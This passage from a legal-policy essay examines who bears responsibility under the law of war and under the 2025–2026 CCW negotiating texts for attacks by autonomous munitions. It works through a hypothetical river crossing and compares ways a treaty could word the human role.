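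| Russia | Central, with drills | Crews for small drones, headquarters for larger strikes | The operation's planner decides | To the planner | Wartime and often hostile |
| Ukraine | Mission command, unevenly applied | Crews, often with a command post watching | Officials favour a human choice | From the pilot to whoever sets the search area | Plentiful but self-interested |

The CCW expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note. If all these governments accepted it, it would bind a pilot in her twenties in Ukraine and a planner at a Russian army headquarters. In China it might bind a committee, and in Australia an official who had approved the control model before the war. Each government could then claim, perhaps sincerely, to comply.

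A minimum rank in the treaty would not make these duties equal. If the treaty required a lieutenant colonel to make the decision, Ukraine would have to refer thousands of fleeting targets to battalion commanders, who would have seconds for each. Russia could carry on as before, because its planner, who never sees the target, already outranks a lieutenant colonel.

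## Whom the law of war holds responsible for an attack

The law of war already places duties on the people behind an attack, and any new commitment on autonomous weapons would add to that law. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which 160 states had joined by 2003 (Gaudreau 2003, *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*). The United States has not joined, though it supports many of the provisions as customary law or as its own long practice. With few exceptions, a person's duties under the protocol depend on what they do in an attack, regardless of rank.

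### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of the protocol requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Its second paragraph puts more specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also refrain from an attack if they can expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

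Another clause requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but it doesn't specify who must do this. Sweden's delegation explained that the article included special provisions for "those who have to carry out attacks", presumably meaning this clause.

Much depends on the word "feasible". Ten states have recorded how they understand it, and Britain takes it to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances. When Britain signed the protocol, it singled out only circumstances relevant to military success. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, warned that such a reading could leave the duty without content. Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified. For the captain at the river, it is feasible to telephone the battalion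 about civilian traffic, but not to read the munition's full test records at two in the morning.

### How far down the duty reaches

According to the official records of the Geneva conference, known by its French initials as the CDDH, the negotiators disagreed about whether planners and deciders included junior officers. In May 1977 the Swiss delegate called the wording ambiguous and said it could burden junior personnel with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Switzerland would read the duties as applying only to the high command. Austria's delegate agreed, and thought junior personnel could not be expected to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the middle of an attack, especially when defending their own country against an invader who dictated how both sides fought.

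Afghanistan voted for the article but wanted clearer guidance for junior commanders, who are "less able to change their course of action" once a fight has begun. Sweden thought the text was clear enough after what it described as considerable efforts to separate the duties of different command levels.

The dispute mattered for individual soldiers because another article of the protocol makes some failures to take precautions a war crime. Delegates who wanted more precise wording argued that people should be able to tell from the text when they were committing a war crime.

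The conference adopted the article by 90 votes to none, with four states abstaining, including Austria. The United States and West Germany put on record that "commanders and others responsible for planning, deciding upon or executing" attacks have to rely on the information available to them at the time. That phrase is broad enough to include a soldier who fires. In its 1987 commentary, which Gaudreau quotes, the ICRC concluded that a very large majority of delegations had wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where even low-ranking officers may have to make grave decisions about civilians. The ICRC added that senior officers must therefore train their juniors well enough to decide correctly.

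Austria's delegate reasonably questioned how much a junior officer can consider under fire. But the captain at the river still decides whether to attack, and exempting captains from the duty would not have passed that decision to anyone better informed.

### Switzerland's battalion rule

Switzerland turned its objection into a reservation, a statement by which a state changes how a treaty applies to it. By the time it signed the protocol, it had lowered the threshold from the high command to the battalion. On ratifying, it declared the second paragraph of Article 57 "binding only on battalion or group commanders and higher echelons". The information available to those commanders when they decided would be decisive. "Group" presumably means a battalion-sized unit, for example in the artillery. Another English version of the declaration, reproduced by the International Institute of Humanitarian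 Law (2021), mentions only the battalion level and above.

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2005) dates the reservation to 17 February 1982 and its withdrawal to 17 June 2005, but gives no reason for the withdrawal. According to the department's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2008), Switzerland had no remaining reservations to the protocol. Switzerland fought no war between 1982 and 2005, so the rule was never tested in combat.

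No other state objected to the reservation, and under the usual treaty rules silence counts as acceptance. Gaudreau regretted this silence and feared that the reservation considerably narrowed the range of people bound by Article 57. Maurice Aubert, a Swiss lawyer, considered the reservation fully justified.

Thirteen states, including Switzerland, made declarations about how commanders take such decisions. Nearly all declared that commanders have to act on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Only Switzerland mentioned a level of command. Austria had made the same argument at the conference but did not include a level of command in its declaration.

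If a Swiss brigade had held the river in 1990, the reservation would have placed the duties in the second paragraph on the battalion commander, who passed on the order hours before the launch, but not on the captain, who chose the settings. Other rules would still have forbidden the captain to attack civilians, but nobody who knew the latest reports from the riverbank would have had a duty under that paragraph to use them.

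Other treaty texts specify who must decide. Under a 1999 protocol on cultural property, only the commander of a battalion-sized or larger force may invoke military necessity to attack a protected monument. The commander of a smaller force may do so if circumstances leave no alternative. In its declaration on Additional Protocol I, Britain promised that it would take certain reprisals against an enemy's violations only after a decision "at the highest level of government".

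For autonomous weapons, the 1999 protocol seems a better model than the Swiss reservation. It gives the duty to the officer who makes the decision, and it allows for a company that has lost contact with its battalion. But commanders rarely need to attack a protected monument, so a battalion commander could make every such decision personally. The same commander could not decide personally on every tank at a ford.

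### A bus on the river road

Suppose the captain at the river sets the same limits as before, but this time a sergeant launches the munitions. One of them dives on a bus full of villagers fleeing the fighting. The villagers had bolted steel plates over the windows, and the software misclassified the bus as an armoured vehicle.

The battalion commander and staff planned the defence of the river, but the captain planned this attack and almost certainly decided on it. If the captain let the sergeant choose whether and when to launch, the sergeant made part of the decision. A sergeant who launched on the captain's order only carried it out. The engineers who taught the software to recognise armour did not plan any particular attack. Their work falls under a different article, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

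| Person | Role | Main legal duty | What would make the person's conduct look much worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion commander | Planned the defence and passed on the order | Precautions in the plan; preparing subordinates | Knew that buses would leave the village and told nobody |
| Captain | Planned and decided on the attack | Verification, choice of weapon, weighing civilian harm | Had heard about the buses and did not ask where they were going |
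| Sergeant | Carried out the attack | Stopping it if the mistake becomes apparent | Saw the bus in time to abort |
| Testers and officials | Prepared the weapon | Legal review, which is a duty of the state | Knew that steel plates fooled the software and left this out of the manual |

This division assumes that the launch of all six munitions is one attack. If each dive is a separate attack, nobody decided on the attack on the bus, and it is hard to say who owed the duties of a planner or decider. The single-attack reading makes more sense. Ten states have declared that they measure military advantage over an attack as a whole and not over isolated parts of it. This gives the reading some support, though the states were not writing about munitions that choose their own targets.

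The captain had to weigh the harm to expect from the launch, which is different from the harm that followed. In the earlier estimate, forty minutes of ordinary traffic produced 0.2 wrongful attacks on average. If a hit kills five people on average, the expected toll is

0.2 × 5 = 1 death.

Many officers would accept that to stop tanks from reaching a retreating brigade. Now suppose that four plated buses come down the road in that time, each carrying forty people, and that the software mistakes half of such buses for armour. The buses alone add

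4 × 0.5 × 40 = 80 expected deaths.

Few officers would defend that decision. But the captain could foresee the deaths only by knowing about both the buses and the steel plates. At the ordinary error rate of 0.5 per cent, the four buses would add only 0.8 expected deaths, so a captain who had heard about the buses but not the plates could estimate the deaths honestly and still launch.

The information rule also works differently when a weapon picks its targets after launch. A court would judge a soldier with a rifle on what the soldier could know when pulling the trigger, but it would judge the captain mainly on what the captain could know before the munitions took off. So when an army moves the decision earlier, the law also requires less of the person who makes it.

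The duty to cancel partly makes up for this, provided that somebody can see the bus. If the enemy has jammed the link, or the sergeant is watching five other munitions, nobody may ever notice the mistake. Article 57 does not expressly require anyone to keep watching. A lawyer could argue that the duty of constant care implies this requirement, or that a careful captain would not have chosen a munition that nobody could recall. The second argument is strong if the company had a recallable munition available, and weaker if it had no other way to stop the tanks.

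### Command responsibility

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, under which a superior can be guilty of failing to deal with subordinates' crimes. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) lists its elements: the superior must have had authority over the subordinate, known or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

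The commander's authority has to be real, a requirement that courts call effective control and define as "the material ability to prevent or repress" crimes or to refer them to the authorities. To assess this in the trial of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges at the International Criminal Court looked at whether a commander could issue orders and see them obeyed, discipline or remove people, withdraw units from the fighting, and control weapons and communications. The court convicted Bemba in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from another country.

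Courts differ on what a superior must have known. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required that a superior had reason to know of the crimes. The International Criminal Court can convict a military commander who should have known, but a civilian superior only if they consciously disregarded clear information. The ICRC points out that superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can be responsible, but they only have to take steps within their power.

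If the sergeant saw the bus clearly, had time to abort, and let the munition dive anyway, the sergeant may have committed a war crime. The captain would share criminal responsibility if the captain had reason to expect such conduct and did nothing, or learned of it later and neither punished nor reported the sergeant. The same test applies to the battalion and brigade commanders. If instead the captain knew about the buses and the plates and launched regardless, the captain would be directly responsible, and command responsibility would matter only for the captain's superiors.

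More likely, nobody knew enough to be criminally responsible. The sergeant committed no crime by launching on an order that looked lawful, so the captain cannot be held responsible for a subordinate's crime. The captain may have breached Article 57 by not telephoning the battalion, but ordinary carelessness does not usually amount to a war crime.

### Whether a machine's mistake leaves nobody to punish

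Some lawyers would close this gap by treating the munition as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a commander's control over such a weapon resembles control over soldiers, because the commander can withdraw or replace it, change what it does, and limit it to an area, a target or a period. Spadaro replies that commands of this kind are given for every weapon. The doctrine of command responsibility concerns a relationship between people, and it requires a crime by someone a court could punish. A munition cannot form intent or be deterred by the threat of prison.

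Spadaro's view fits the law better. Calling the munition a subordinate would also do little to help the villagers, because a prosecutor would still have to prove that the captain had reason to know it would attack a bus. If the captain did have reason to know, the prosecutor could probably charge the captain directly.

Crootof (2016) concludes in *War torts* that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without any human acting intentionally or recklessly. She argues that no one can or should be criminally liable in those cases. Her claim that no one should be criminally liable matters for armies that delegate, because after eighty deaths there would be pressure to convict somebody, and the captain, whose name is on the settings, would be the easiest to find. Convicting a captain who had made every feasible check would be unjust, and it might teach other captains to ask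 fewer questions.

Human forces also kill people by mistake without committing crimes, as the Patriot crew apparently did when it shot down the British Tornado in 2003. Autonomy increases the number of deaths for which each person involved knew part of the danger, but not enough to be criminally responsible. The state may owe compensation, because the protocol makes it responsible for what its armed forces do. But it owes compensation only for violations, and there may not have been one if everyone took feasible precautions.

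Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, thinks the gap is much smaller. A major and military lawyer in the US Army, he proposes to define meaningful human control, the phrase that many campaigners prefer, as "the control necessary to facilitate responsible command". Under his definition, the designers of a weapon must enable commanders to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and pass this on to their forces;
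- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Miller's main example is an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks along roads. If it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would, the commander could keep it away from towns, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might also need protected zones or a supervising operator. If supervision was legally necessary, the weapon would have to stop attacking when it lost its link to the operator. Miller would accept minimal controls for a much more accurate weapon.

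Miller's definition gives a clearer result for the bus than Article 57 does. The captain could limit time and area but did not know about the steel plates. If the army had no way to pass that knowledge from the testers to the captain, the company did not have meaningful human control that night, even though the captain chose every setting. The definition also suits delegation, because Miller applies the obligations of command at every level. He does not say which level must hold each kind of knowledge, though he expects a high echelon with technical experts to handle investigations.

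Miller argues that an accident can be truly unforeseeable only once, because commanders who keep using the weapon without correcting the fault will know it could happen again. This is persuasive if the same company hits a second plated bus, but less so if the second strike comes from a company a hundred kilometres away that never heard about the first. In that case, a headquarters that withheld the report could be at fault. Software can also fail in new ways. The weapon might next hit a tractor carrying scrap metal, or an update might fix one error and introduce another. Miller acknowledges that investigators need software whose decisions they can explain. Without it, he thinks, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

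Miller writes that a commander who fails to prevent a weapon's inappropriate use of force may be criminally liable, but command responsibility in the strict sense would still require a crime by a human subordinate, as Spadaro insists. Miller's proposal therefore works better as a standard for designing and using weapons than as a theory of criminal liability.

Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army officer, argues in *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016) that every soldier is in a sense an autonomous weapon, since no commander can be certain what a soldier will do. Sending soldiers into battle is lawful because training and responsible command make them likely to obey the law. Corn would therefore not ban autonomous weapons outright, but would let armies field them only after showing that they inspire at least as much confidence as a soldier.

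He compares two older weapons to show that this confidence depends on the setting. Neither an anti-personnel mine nor the Navy's Close-In Weapon System can distinguish civilians from soldiers. Many states have banned the mine, but hardly anyone objects to the ship's gun, because fast, low-flying objects at sea are almost always missiles. By this reasoning, the river munition is like the gun while the far bank is empty, but much more like the mine once buses use the road.

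Corn thereby explains why a weapon that passed its tests could still be unsuitable that night. His test is less useful after the bus has been hit. Both the officials who approved the weapon and the captain who used it had confidence in it, and such confidence can be reasonable and still prove misplaced. Confidence in soldiers also rests on discipline, which has no effect on a munition. Spadaro, citing Corn's discussion of responsible command, notes that commanders can only trust that developers have built the weapon to comply with the law. The captain at the river would rely on people outside the chain of command, whom no officer in the brigade could discipline.

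### Duties without ranks

SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the question of who must respect the rules as a key legal issue for autonomous weapons. The word "commander" does little to narrow the answer, because the ICRC uses it for everyone from strategic leaders "down to those non-commissioned members with only a few subordinates". Both the sergeant at the river and the corporal who launched the munitions in the earlier version could be commanders in this sense.

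An army can therefore change who owes the duties of Article 57 by changing who plans or decides on an attack. If the brigade staff choose the munition's area and duration and the captain only orders the launch, the staff are planners and must take the precautions required of planners. If a captain tells a private to choose the settings, the private may become a planner too. The article does not forbid this, although the captain would have to answer for leaving the choice to someone without the training to make it.

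The protocol also allows an army to divide the work so that the person who decides lacks information that others have. The captain must seek whatever information is feasible to obtain, and superiors must prepare their subordinates, but no rule requires the officer who sets the limits to have read the test results or spoken to a lawyer. States must make legal advisers available to commanders "at the appropriate level", but the protocol does not define that level, so an army can comply without assigning a lawyer to the drone company.

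## What international commitments say about human judgment

The law of war lets each army choose who plans and decides on an attack. Governments could narrow that choice through commitments on AI weapons. They have made several since 2019, but these are political promises without legal force, and none specifies what rank someone must hold to plan or decide on an attack.

### Promises outside a treaty

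In 2019 the states in the CCW expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Under one, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another calls for accountability through, among other things, "a responsible chain of human command and control". A third allows people and machines to interact in various forms and at various stages of a weapon's life. The river company would satisfy all three, whether the judgment came from the captain, the corporal or the officials who approved the munition.

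The chain-of-command principle excludes very little, since every regular army has such a chain. Stop Killer Robots stressed in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that chains of command "will and must always be human" in any case. The principle might exclude a militia whose leaders cannot discipline anyone.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration in February 2023 as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines", according to The Washington Times (2023). More than fifty governments later joined it. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence uses, such as weapons. States should also train the people who use or approve these systems to judge when to use them. At the river, the senior officials would be those who approved the munition for service, and the captain would be one of the trained users. But officials can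 oversee a deployment without approving individual attacks, and the declaration leaves the authority to strike to each army.

In February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration of 20 principles. According to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, the signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign. About sixty states, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024. An army must do slightly more to have a clear chain of command than a responsible one, because somebody should be able to establish afterwards whether the captain or the brigade commander held the authority when the munition attacked.

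Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the same subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Taken literally, "always" is stricter than anything in the other promises. But both a corporal who launches a munition and a major who approves a thousand targets in a shift are involved in the decision. Without an agreed text, neither government could easily show that the other had broken its promise.

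### The expert group's December 2025 draft

The expert group has come closest to writing law. From 2024 to 2026 its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' positions in a draft and kept revising it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a sentence in the draft.

The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains the central requirement in one line: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It then lists measures that states "should" take:

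- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, which includes having a human assess the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics;
- make sure that those responsible for using a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without a human;
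- make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The captain at the river met the second measure almost exactly, with four attacks on tracked armoured vehicles in forty minutes within a defined area. The draft also requires "a human" to make the legal assessment, but does not specify at what level or when. A lawyer in the capital could make it when the army buys the munition, or the captain could make it at two in the morning. The lawyer would do it better in most respects, but only the captain could know who was on the far bank.

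Two provisions of the draft concern operating the weapons within a chain of command. Under the first, states "should" do this as a measure of judgment and control. Under the second, states "must" ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within such a chain. An army would therefore have a firm duty to be able to hold somebody to account, but a weaker duty to have that person exercise judgment beforehand. States "must" also take all the measures of judgment and control into account in design, development and use, but an army could consider a limit on duration and then decide against it.

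### Whether control comes before judgment

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July 2026. The draft kept most of the December measures. In a statement to the group on 1 September, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. She also asked them to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

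The Chair had by then proposed to write "control and human judgment" instead. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows how much the order mattered to the delegations. Israel's delegate said people were likely to read the old phrase as requiring ongoing human control of the weapon, when they could also exercise judgment through design, operating parameters, mission planning and activation. Britain's delegate argued that human control is only one part of the controls an army needs, and that human judgment is the critical part. Pakistan's delegate feared that "control" without "human" might come to mean something a machine applies to itself. Norway's delegate called the old phrase "already a major concession" and was very sceptical of reversing it.

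A second dispute concerned a proviso. The Chair proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law of war. Pakistan's delegate objected that a state could satisfy the whole paragraph by making this determination in good faith, even if it had no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway's delegate made a similar point. Israel's delegate objected instead that the proviso might require a human determination for each use, which in Israel's view the law of war does not require.

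Shortly after two, the captain at the river decides that only enemy armour is likely to use the ford. The ambulance arrives at 2:31. The captain has complied with the Chair's proviso, but Pakistan's delegate would also ask whether anyone could still have stopped the munition.

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to give effect to their judgment while the weapon operates. Singapore's delegate thought this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible against missiles that arrive within seconds. Norway's delegate replied that it implied only that if the law requires a judgment at some point, the person who makes it must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point.

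Norway's interpretation suits armies that delegate command, because the duty falls on whoever is responsible for the judgment at the time. Suppose the battalion radios at 2:25 that its scouts are heading for the ford. The captain would then have to reassess and be able to call off the munitions. If the company expects jamming, it would have to choose a search short enough that the judgment made at launch stays sound until the search ends. Singapore's example is a weaker objection than it seems, because an air-defence crew seldom learns anything new in the ten seconds before a missile arrives.

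The Chair's proposal also dropped the number of attacks from the list of limits, on the grounds that "scale" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted that limit restored. Norway's delegate said that capping the number of attacks, and requiring someone to authorise the weapon again after it reaches the cap, was a very practical way to keep its behaviour in line with the commander's intent.

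The delegations also disagreed about how binding the measures should be. The ICRC's delegate called them a minimum baseline that no state should treat as optional, and pointed out that they set no maximum for area or time. Israel's delegate wanted to introduce them with the words "can include, where appropriate". Canada's delegate did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Norway's delegate praised the Chair's wording because it called the measures neither mandatory nor optional. States could agree on that wording because it left open whether the measures were binding, so it would settle little.

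### What the adopted report lost

On 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft from which he had removed one paragraph, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language. He thought "should" would be just as bad, because it would make existing legal duties sound voluntary. Austria's delegate regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, so it was presumably the December text's duty not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war.

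The same problem affects the rest of the text. A state that believes the law already requires human judgment can accept "must", whereas a state that sees judgment as one means of complying with the law will want "should" or "can". The American delegate said the main remaining work was to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle, which he called a technical exercise. South Korea's delegate thought the group had reached its goal, and Switzerland's called the draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against weakening it.

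The United States and Russia weakened it the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation, describes nearly fifteen hours of revision after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked campaigners to leave. Le Poidevin, a journalist who covered the final day, also reported late American and Russian deletions, citing two diplomatic sources. The group then adopted its report by consensus.

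| Subject | December 2025 draft | What negotiators had done by 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making or acquiring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed the paragraph |
| Judgment and control | "Human judgement and control is needed" | Kept the requirement, with "control" first |
| Responsible chain of command | "Should" for control, "must" for accountability | Kept it on 3 September; none of the reported deletions concerns it |
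| Human legal assessment | "Should" | Removed a human review of targets that AI identifies |
| Ethical considerations | "Should" | Removed them |
| Engagement limits | "Should", for target type, duration, area and number of attacks | Kept measures on control, after the Chair proposed dropping the number |
| Military objects only | "Should" | Removed the restriction by July |
| Understanding the weapon | States "should" ensure that people understand it | Required only that people can understand its use and effects |
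| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Absent | Added these terms by July and removed them on the last day |
| Design and development | States "must" take the measures into account | Removed the references |

The report lost somewhat less from the December draft than news reports suggest. The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" were added only in 2026, and Mexico's delegate welcomed some of them two days before they were removed, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. Human Rights Watch complained that the report now refers only to the law of war, not to international law in general. The Chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the Americans had proposed and Norway's delegate thought meant much the same as the old one.

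The loss of the human assessment is more serious for armies that delegate. In the December draft, it was part of the measure on the chain of command. On 3 September the Chair split a measure, probably this one, in two to make its beginning stand out, and kept the rest separately because many states considered it essential. This made the second half easy to delete. Apparently the deletion removed the requirement that someone in the chain of command consider the law, and left the chain of command itself, which every army already has. The Post described the deleted provision as a human review of targets before an attack, which is stricter than anything in the December draft. Read literally, such a provision would have banned the river munitions, because nobody reviews their targets.

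The American position has some merit. Additional Protocol I already puts duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and a loose paraphrase could make those duties less clear. "Ethical considerations" would also have been hard for the captain to apply at the ford. But the protocol does not bind the United States, and the deleted sentence would have confirmed that a human must make the assessment. Removing it makes it easier to defend Israel's view that the law concerns only outcomes.

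The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" received less attention. The Chair explained, correctly, that understanding is hard to guarantee. But a munition with a clear manual now meets the requirement even if the captain has never read the manual. The testers who knew that the software confuses ambulances with troop carriers would only have had to document the problem, not tell the captain about it.

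Supporters of a treaty still accepted the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The Chair presented the report a week later and called it "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the report's ambition was "quite below our expectations".

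### Who operates a network

Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". SIPRI records that China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which most states wanted to delete.

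*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines the first half of this definition. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, so a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair said the new phrase meant the same, but Sari doubts it because parts can operate together much more loosely. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another node may confirm it and a third may attack, and the nodes can swap these roles between attacks. What counts as the weapon then changes too, and it may not be possible to settle this in advance. Since the definition depends on what the combination can do, it might even cover sensors that merely could contribute to an attack, and states might have to legally review them as parts of a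 weapon.

If the weapon has no clear boundary, it is hard to identify the "human being operating the system". Suppose the captain's drone films a truck, software at division confirms it as a target, and a munition from another brigade attacks it without anyone's approval. The captain was operating the drone, an officer at division was supervising the software, and a corporal had launched the munition an hour earlier. Any of the three might count as the operator. If one of them intervenes even slightly, such as by clicking to accept the drone's track, a government could claim that the network is not an autonomous weapon and that none of the report's requirements applies to it.

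The December draft was clearer on this point. It referred to a human operator's intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator sets its target parameters. Paragraph 25, as Sari quotes it, does not tie the intervention to those tasks, so a government might argue that the captain intervened by setting the limits, even though the captain never saw the ambulance.

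The definition also leaves out decision-support software, so the requirement for human judgment applies to a weapon that attacks without approval, but not to an approval that an officer gives in 43 seconds.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the convention's Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties in Geneva, endorse the group's text and decide what to do next. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states had said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. JURIST, a legal news service, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led these states. They argued that existing law was not written for automated targeting decisions.

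The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law is enough. Its delegate had said in September that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide for themselves what forms and methods of control to use. China's delegate favoured developing rules within the convention and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not commit China to a treaty.

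*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. On the last night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning it became an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text no longer contained that phrase, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

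The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the convention. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stronger, but the states whose armies are most likely to use these weapons could refuse to join it.

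The ICRC also makes more specific proposals than most of the treaty's supporters. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then and a civilian vehicle by the afternoon. The river munitions already target only armoured vehicles, so they would comply, but the rule would not have protected the plated bus, which the software misidentified as a tank.

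### Five ways to write the duty

Whoever writes the next text will have to describe the human role, and could do so in at least five ways. The wordings here are invented for comparison.

| Approach | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| General standard | States must ensure context-appropriate human judgment over every use of an autonomous weapon. |
| Minimum rank | Only the commander of a battalion or larger force may authorise an activation. |
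| Limits on use | No activation may last longer than an hour, allow more than four attacks or cover an inhabited place. |
| Decisions nobody may delegate | Only a person may set or widen the target type, area and duration; only a brigade commander may authorise use where civilians are likely. |
| Named person | Before each activation, the force must record who is responsible for it. |

The general standard is the only one states have nearly agreed on. Its advantages are that it applies to both a ship's gun and a river munition, and that lawyers can define it more precisely over time, as they have with "feasible". But the river company complies with it whatever the captain does. The army could count the legal review from years before as its human judgment, leave the munition on its factory settings and have a private launch it. If the munition destroyed an ambulance, the government could reply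 that this was the appropriate level of judgment in the context of a retreat at night.

A minimum rank is much easier to understand. The battalion commander would have to authorise the launch, and might know that scouts were still out. But when the enemy starts jamming, the captain can no longer ask, and must either let the tanks cross or break the treaty. The drafters could add an exception for units that have lost contact, like the one in the 1999 protocol on cultural property, but in a war where links fail every night, most launches would fall under it. The battalion commander could also satisfy the rule on paper by signing an order at dusk that authorises every launch until six. An officer of the right rank would then have authorised the attack on the ambulance eight hours before it happened, knowing less than the captain did.

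Limits on use apply equally to a captain and a general, and still apply if authority moves between them during the night. They also reduce harm directly, as the earlier estimate for the river road showed. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one activation and one weapon. If the captain launches a fresh group every hour from two o'clock until six, each search stays within the limits, yet the company has permitted sixteen attacks in four hours. At the error rate assumed earlier, with 60 other vehicles an hour, the chance of at least one wrongful attack rises from 26 per cent for a single hour to 70 per cent for the night. That might be acceptable if the captain looked at the latest reports before each launch, but the hourly limit achieves nothing if a timer launches each group.

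The cap on attacks has a similar flaw. Each river munition destroys itself when it attacks, so a limit of four attacks per weapon would never restrict it. A company could launch thirty without breaking the rule. The cap works only if it covers everything launched together, and lawyers would dispute which munitions form a "combination" under paragraph 25. A single limit would also suit some settings badly. An hour is a long time on a road full of refugees but very short for a drone hunting submarines in an empty ocean, so states would probably either set the limits too high to matter or leave them to each army.

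A list of decisions that nobody may delegate can keep those decisions from machines or from junior people. The December draft restricted machines by requiring a human to be involved in significant changes to the mission. Israel's delegate objected that this would rule out lawful updates within limits that people had already approved. The river brigade's rules restrict junior people, who may not decide on attacks near the village. Restricting junior people is worthwhile only for a few grave choices, because a brigade commander can handle three such requests in a night but not three hundred.

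An army can evade either kind of requirement through the settings. If only a person may widen the area, the captain can draw a box around the whole valley at the start, so that nobody needs to widen it later. If only a brigade commander may authorise use "where civilians are likely", the staff can declare the valley evacuated. The brigade commander could also approve a rule in advance that lets the munitions cross towards the village if they detect tanks there. A person would then have taken the decision, as the treaty requires, but before the situation arose.

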